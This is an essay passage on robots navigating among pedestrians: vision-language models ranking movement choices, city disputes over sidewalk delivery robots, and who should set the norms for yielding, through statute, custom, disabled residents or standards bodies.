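Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAction-SocialNav*, trained a small model to choose and rank several actions from six options: forward, forward-left, forward-right, turn left, turn right and stop. Annotators removed the actions that would cause a collision, then ranked the rest first by how comfortable a distance they kept from people and then by progress. They included stopping only when it was necessary or as a fallback. This rule already assumes a norm about when to stop, and a parent at a bus shelter might well have ranked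 stopping first.

On 79 test scenes, the model's first choice was acceptable 76% of the time, and all its proposals were acceptable in 59.5% of scenes. GPT-4o and Claude, which had no training for the task, produced only acceptable proposals in 0% and 2.5% of scenes. This comparison favours the small model because it had learned from 710 scenes that the team annotated under the same rules. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) also found that a small trained model did better than GPT-4o and Claude, which had not been trained for the task.

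A ranked list is more useful to a planner than a single recommendation, because the planner can fall back on the second action if the first is blocked. In *Social-LLaVA*, Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 40,000 questions and answers that people wrote about 2,000 scenes from the Austin recordings. Fifteen judges rated its recommended actions 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.77 for GPT-4V. In one scene, a pillar narrows a corridor and someone is approaching. The trained model recommended halting to give way, while the other two recommended driving on, which would have blocked the person. But when Payandeh and colleagues put their model on a robot, they linked its words to three fixed movements (straight, left and right), none of which is a halt.

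### Norms in words, without a guarantee

The strongest reason to use these models is that people can give them local norms in plain language. An operator could add a sentence such as "Customers here order by phone and may stand anywhere while they wait", whereas a hand-written planner would need a new predicate and a way to detect it. The NormGym results suggest that a language model usually follows a norm it has been given. Without such a sentence, the model relies on its training data. *NormViz* (2026) tested 21 models on norms shown in images. Most did worse on countries in the Global South and outside the West, though Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the exceptions.

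Explanations are a more doubtful advantage. If a robot reports that it went behind someone because she was queueing, an engineer can check whether she was. But a model may give a sensible reason that had little to do with its answer. Li and colleagues found correct answers without the right support, as did Rudas and Kuzmenko. An explanation can help someone find a mistake, but it doesn't show that the model will get the next case right.

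The planner can't supply the missing guarantee either. It can measure whether a trajectory keeps 0.5 m from everyone, but it has no independent way to check that the model detected the photographer.

A robot can at least look for signs that the model is unsure. Bu, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, worked with a rubbish bin on wheels that had to decide which people in a university café to approach. Their system consults the model only when someone's gaze shifts or the robot comes within 1.2 m, which cut the number of consultations from 487 to 129. In one version it asks the model five times and calculates

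u = 1 − n/5,

where n is the number of answers that agree with the majority. A split of three to two gives u = 0.4. If u is above a set threshold, the robot puts off the decision and gathers more evidence. This catches answers that vary from one attempt to the next, but a model that misreads the scene the same way five times gets u = 0.

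## Whose norms should a machine follow, and who decides?

Even a robot that recognised every queue and every photographer would still be following rules that somebody had chosen. In 2026, several North American cities were arguing about who should choose the rules for meal-delivery robots.

### Petitions, bans and pilots

Chicago licensed the robot delivery company Coco Robotics in November 2024, and a second company, Serve Robotics, started there in September 2025. Josh Robertson, a resident, has petitioned the city to halt the robots until it has evaluated them and made rules. More than 4,600 people had signed by October 2026, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. The petition's organiser told The Independent that on meeting a robot with its headlights on, "we instinctively got out of its way".

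One Chicago alderman surveyed his ward about letting delivery robots into more of it, and nearly 83% of about 500 respondents strongly disagreed. He refused the expansion but let Coco keep operating in its existing area, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. Elsewhere in the city, Serve moved into three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents in December, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. The city's pilot programme for the robots expires in May 2027 unless the city council extends it or ends it sooner.

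Toronto's council banned robots from pavements and cycle lanes in December 2021. Carey (2021) reported in *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* that the ban would last until a provincial pilot scheme was in place, and a BBC report from June 2026, republished by MyJoyOnline, describes it as still in force. The city has less power over its roads. When Ontario approved a trial of driverless three-wheeled delivery vehicles on Toronto's roads, the City of Toronto told councillors in *Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto Under the Highway Traffic Act* (2025) that it had "no regulatory authority" over the trial.

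In Glendale, California, Ardy Kassakhian complained to the BBC that no one had asked the council for permission to operate robots there. He had also seen a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person. The council considered a temporary ban, then voted in September for a one-year pilot in which two operators have 30 robots each. Julie Butcher reports in the Crescenta Valley Weekly that the city can cancel the agreements with 30 days' notice, and that Kassakhian, as mayor, voted against the pilot.

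Santa Monica has 50 to 100 delivery robots, all from Coco, and receives few complaints about them. Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* quotes the official in charge, who hears "every once in a while" from someone a robot has treated rudely.

It's hard to tell from this evidence how well the robots behave. The people who answered the ward survey chose to do so, and a petition doesn't count residents who don't mind the robots. The silence in Santa Monica is also weak evidence, because someone who steps off the kerb for a robot will rarely call the city about it, and a wheelchair user who starts avoiding a street doesn't appear in any log. A study that Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young cite in Policy Options comes closer to measuring the robots' behaviour. Over five days in 2021, researchers on an Arizona campus recorded 40 dangerous near-misses and 60 moderately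 risky encounters between pedestrians and delivery robots, and blamed the robots for most of them. The study covered only one campus, and the robots it observed are now five years old.

The operators' replies mostly don't address whose norms the robots should follow. Starship Technologies, which runs robots in Britain, told the BBC that they are "friendly" and "polite", but didn't say by whose standard. A Serve director said of robot delivery in Chicago, "It is not a mandate". That is true for customers, who can order another way, but people who didn't order anything also meet the robots on the pavement.

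Disability advocates have more specific objections. In *Important Victory! Toronto City Council Today Banned Robots from Sidewalks* (2021), the AODA Alliance points out that a blind person may not know a robot is coming, that a robot can block a wheelchair, and that one brushing past could knock over someone with poor balance. The alliance also doubts that anyone could enforce rules, since nobody can tell by looking at a robot whether a remote driver is supervising it, or how many other robots that driver is steering.

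### What a statute leaves to the engineer

Florida's statute on personal delivery devices, section 316.2071, gives a robot on the pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it "must not unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic" and must "yield the right-of-way to pedestrians". In 2021 Ontario proposed a similar duty to yield for its pilot, and limited devices to a width of 74 cm, a weight of 125 kg and a speed of 10 km/h on pavements. In the City of Toronto's *Automated Micro-Utility Device Oversight and Regulations* (2021), the chair of the city's accessibility committee summarised the duty as "A requirement to yield to pedestrians (no details on how)".

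An engineer has to supply the details. One reasonable reading of "yield" is that nobody should have to change course because of the robot. Let p⁰ᵢ(t) be where person i would be after t seconds if the robot weren't there. The constraint is then

‖x(t) − p⁰ᵢ(t)‖ ≥ R for every person i and every t from 0 to T.

The forecast deliberately leaves out people's reactions to the robot, unlike in the freezing robot problem, where the omission is unintended. The reason is that a robot hasn't yielded to someone who had to step aside for it. As a result, the robot can never ask people in a queue to let it through.

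The statute specifies neither R nor T. Suppose the narrow strip beside the bus shelter is 4 m long, the robot moves at 1 m/s and a parent with a pushchair walks towards it at 1.3 m/s. If T is 2 seconds, the robot may enter the strip and detect the conflict only halfway along, when it has to reverse. If T is 6 seconds, it probably waits outside. Both behaviours could plausibly count as yielding, but the parent would notice the difference.

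"Unreasonably interfere" is even less specific. If an engineer measured interference as seconds of delay and limited the total, a robot that delayed 200 people by one second each would score the same as one that delayed a single person by 200 seconds. In 2019 a robot in Pittsburgh blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. That delay would barely change the average over the day's encounters. A limit on the longest delay to any one person would catch it, but would still count a second in the road the same as a second on the pavement.

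In practice, the legislature decides who has priority, and the company decides how far away and how early the robot yields, and how much it inconveniences others in doing so. Coco's robots have a buffer around them that makes them slow down and then stop, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). A co-founder of another operator, Robot.com, told Tu that robots shouldn't use a pavement too narrow for them to pass someone in a wheelchair, but declined to name a minimum width. If the robot is 0.6 m wide and the wheelchair 0.7 m, the 1.5 m strip leaves 0.2 m to spare, which is enough for a company that wants 0.1 m between them but not for one that wants 0.3 m. A court might eventually decide which gap is reasonable if somebody sues.

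The statute also has gaps. Tu describes two delivery robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed out. Both had to yield to pedestrians, but that duty doesn't determine which robot goes first.

### Custom, law, deference or a veto

If companies shouldn't settle these numbers alone, one option is to follow local custom, since the people on a street seem well placed to set its norms. The University of Toronto Robotics Institute (2021) made a related argument against the city's ban, saying that Torontonians had a chance to build their own culture and values into robots.

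At the bus shelter, however, there may be no custom about robots to follow. People in Chicago stepped aside by reflex, and a robot trained on their behaviour would learn that people give way to robots, even though its own arrival had caused them to do so. Custom can also be unfair. Drivers in Portland yielded less readily to Black pedestrians, and one can imagine a street where everyone expects wheelchair users to wait until walkers have gone through. A robot that followed custom there would make them wait too.

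Following the law avoids some of this. Elected officials make laws in public, residents can campaign to change them, and laws against discrimination can override an unfair custom. But laws are often written after the machines are already in use. *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議*, in the Chinese-language World Journal, reports that Coco had 20 robots in downtown San José under an informal understanding while officials were still writing the rules. Officials called this a learning phase. At the shelter, as in Florida, the law may say only that the machine must "yield". A legislature can also write an unfair custom into law, and following the law then makes matters worse.

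A simpler policy is for the robot always to defer to people. It gives a clear answer at the shelter, where the robot backs out. It also avoids the unfair custom as long as the robot detects everyone equally well, because it gives way to the wheelchair user as readily as to anyone else. The difficulty is how long the robot may have to wait. If people arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the robot needs g clear seconds to get through the strip, its average wait is

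(e^(λg) − λg − 1) / λ.

With g = 9 seconds and one person every 8 seconds, the robot waits about 8 seconds. With one person every 2 seconds, it waits nearly 3 minutes, taking up space near the shelter the whole time. An operator might accept this, or keep the robot off busy streets. Deference still doesn't settle what to do when people's interests conflict. If the robot backs out for the pushchair and blocks a wheelchair user behind it, it needs a rule for choosing between the two people.

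Toronto came closest to letting the people most affected set the limits. Its accessibility committee unanimously recommended the ban after hearing from disabled residents. One argument for this approach is that an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose the burden of stepping aside is 1 point for most people but 50 for a wheelchair user, because she has to find a dropped kerb and go round by the road. If one person in 100 uses a wheelchair, the average burden is 1.49 points. A planner that gains 2 points by keeping going will therefore make everyone step aside, because the gain exceeds the average burden. Wheelchair users would reject that rule. They also know things that an engineer may not, such as how far back the nearest dropped kerb is.

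One objection is that disabled people don't all want the same thing. Sheri Burns, who used to run an independent-living centre in Silicon Valley, told reporters that she worried about people who use wheelchairs and walking frames, but she also said robots could give residents with limited mobility more ways to get groceries. Coco now passes on reports of blocked pavements to an app for blind pedestrians. A committee can also set the wrong limit, and a complete ban prevents trips that would have bothered nobody.

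I think the people who stand to lose most have the best claim to set the hard constraints, such as minimum widths and the longest time a robot may block a dropped kerb. Those limits would need legal force. Custom can decide choices that harm nobody either way, such as which side to pass on. None of the four cities has quite this arrangement, though West Hollywood's contract has parts of it. According to Tu, the contract penalises operators for accessibility violations and puts the fines, fees and a share of advertising revenue into improving pavements.

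Residents might also refuse to let robots observe them closely enough to tell whether they are waiting to cross. The company running Toronto's road trial doesn't blur pedestrians' faces in its recordings, because faces help it predict who is about to step out. In Chicago, Coco and Serve face two class actions alleging that their robots' cameras illegally collect biometric data, which both companies deny. A city could reasonably prefer robots that see less and give way to everyone near a kerb.

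### Does a robot have any claim to go first?

A robot doesn't mind waiting. If it has any claim to priority, the claim must come from somebody it serves, and that person's stake varies a great deal:

| Machine | Who loses when it waits | Toronto's proposed ban of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot with a meal | a customer at home, whose food arrives slightly later | applies |
| Powered wheelchair | its user, who is there on the pavement | does not apply |
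| Robot carrying medicine | a patient, for whom minutes may or may not matter | applies |

The wheelchair user has the same claim as any pedestrian, whether she or a computer is steering. If she and the parent with the pushchair reach the shelter at the same time, they have to settle who goes first as any two people would. If the parent meets the delivery robot instead and the robot reverses for 12 seconds, a customer's dinner arrives 12 seconds later. The customer may be disabled and depend on deliveries. That strengthens her claim to have the service, but a 12-second delay still matters little to her.

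A human courier with the same meal might not have to back up, because he has a claim of his own that a machine lacks. He gets tired, he has as much right to be on the pavement as the parent, and he will give way to somebody else tomorrow.

Under Florida law, the robot must yield to pedestrians but otherwise has a pedestrian's rights, so a driver may have to stop for it at a crossing. This makes sense as traffic management, since drivers can't always see whether a person or a machine is about to cross, but less sense as a judgement of whose time matters, because it can make a person wait for a machine.

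Medicine is the hardest of the three cases. A robot carrying an inhaler to someone having an asthma attack should go first, while one carrying a repeat prescription can wait, but people on the pavement can't tell them apart. If a flashing light were enough to claim urgency, every operator would have a reason to switch it on. Ambulances pose the same problem, so the law restricts who may use a siren. Someone other than the operator would similarly need to control when a robot can claim priority.

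Toronto's proposed definition covers any powered device that is automated or remotely controlled and "transports itself and/or conducts tasks", unless it carries passengers. Taken literally, it would also cover a robot that walks ahead of a blind person to guide her, an automated snowplough that clears the pavement for wheelchairs, and perhaps an empty self-driving wheelchair on its way to its user. The proposal presumably wasn't meant to ban these. A definition based on whom the machine serves would fit its purpose better, but a police officer couldn't tell by looking whether a machine met it.

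### Common standards

A robot maker would prefer one standard to separate rules in every city. The International Organization for Standardization is developing ISO 4448, a series on mobile robots in public places. Experts nominated by national standards bodies draft ISO standards, and those bodies vote on them. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings more easily than a local disability group can. The standards are voluntary unless a government adopts them.

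An international committee is a good way to settle conventions. If every robot used the same sound for "I am waiting for you", a blind person could learn it once, and almost any distinctive sound would do. Who waits at a narrow gap is a different kind of question, because the answer leaves some people worse off. A committee could standardise how cities state a minimum width or a longest permitted delay, and let each city set the number.

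Parliament chose the benchmark for road vehicles in Great Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to prepare safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average driver is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. British courts have long used a nearly identical phrase to judge careless driving, so lawyers have many decisions to draw on. The Secretary of State must consult road users and industry on the principles, and lays them before Parliament.

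The phrase "careful and competent" describes a person instead of a rule, as the ordinary practice of seamen does at sea, so somebody still has to work out what that person would do. The test is easiest to apply to crashes. Careful and competent drivers disagree about whether a car may edge forward through a crowd, so the test helps less with that question, which the law commissions left open. The test is also about safety, so a car could pass it and still be inconsiderate.

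The robotaxi company Waymo chose its own benchmark. In June 2026 it presented its Reference Driver, ReD. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) describes ReD as a virtual human driver, which Waymo likened to a behavioural crash dummy. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represented a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Such a model has an advantage over a phrase in a statute because engineers can run it through thousands of simulated conflicts and compare its reactions with the car's. But if it is to represent good manners as well as quick reactions, someone has to filter the human driving it is based on, for instance by deciding whether a rolling stop counts as normal. Waymo's own employees make that decision, and the model will be used to evaluate Waymo's cars.

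Late in 2025 Waymo announced that it was reprogramming its cars to be less cautious and "more confidently assertive", according to a columnist in the Los Angeles Times. She later rode in one that nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, while other drivers gave it nasty looks. Many human drivers in Los Angeles would have done the same, so the manoeuvre may well have been right by local custom. A car that waited for a clear gap at rush hour might also have blocked the side street for a long time. But Waymo decided how assertive its cars should be, and other road users had no formal part in the decision.
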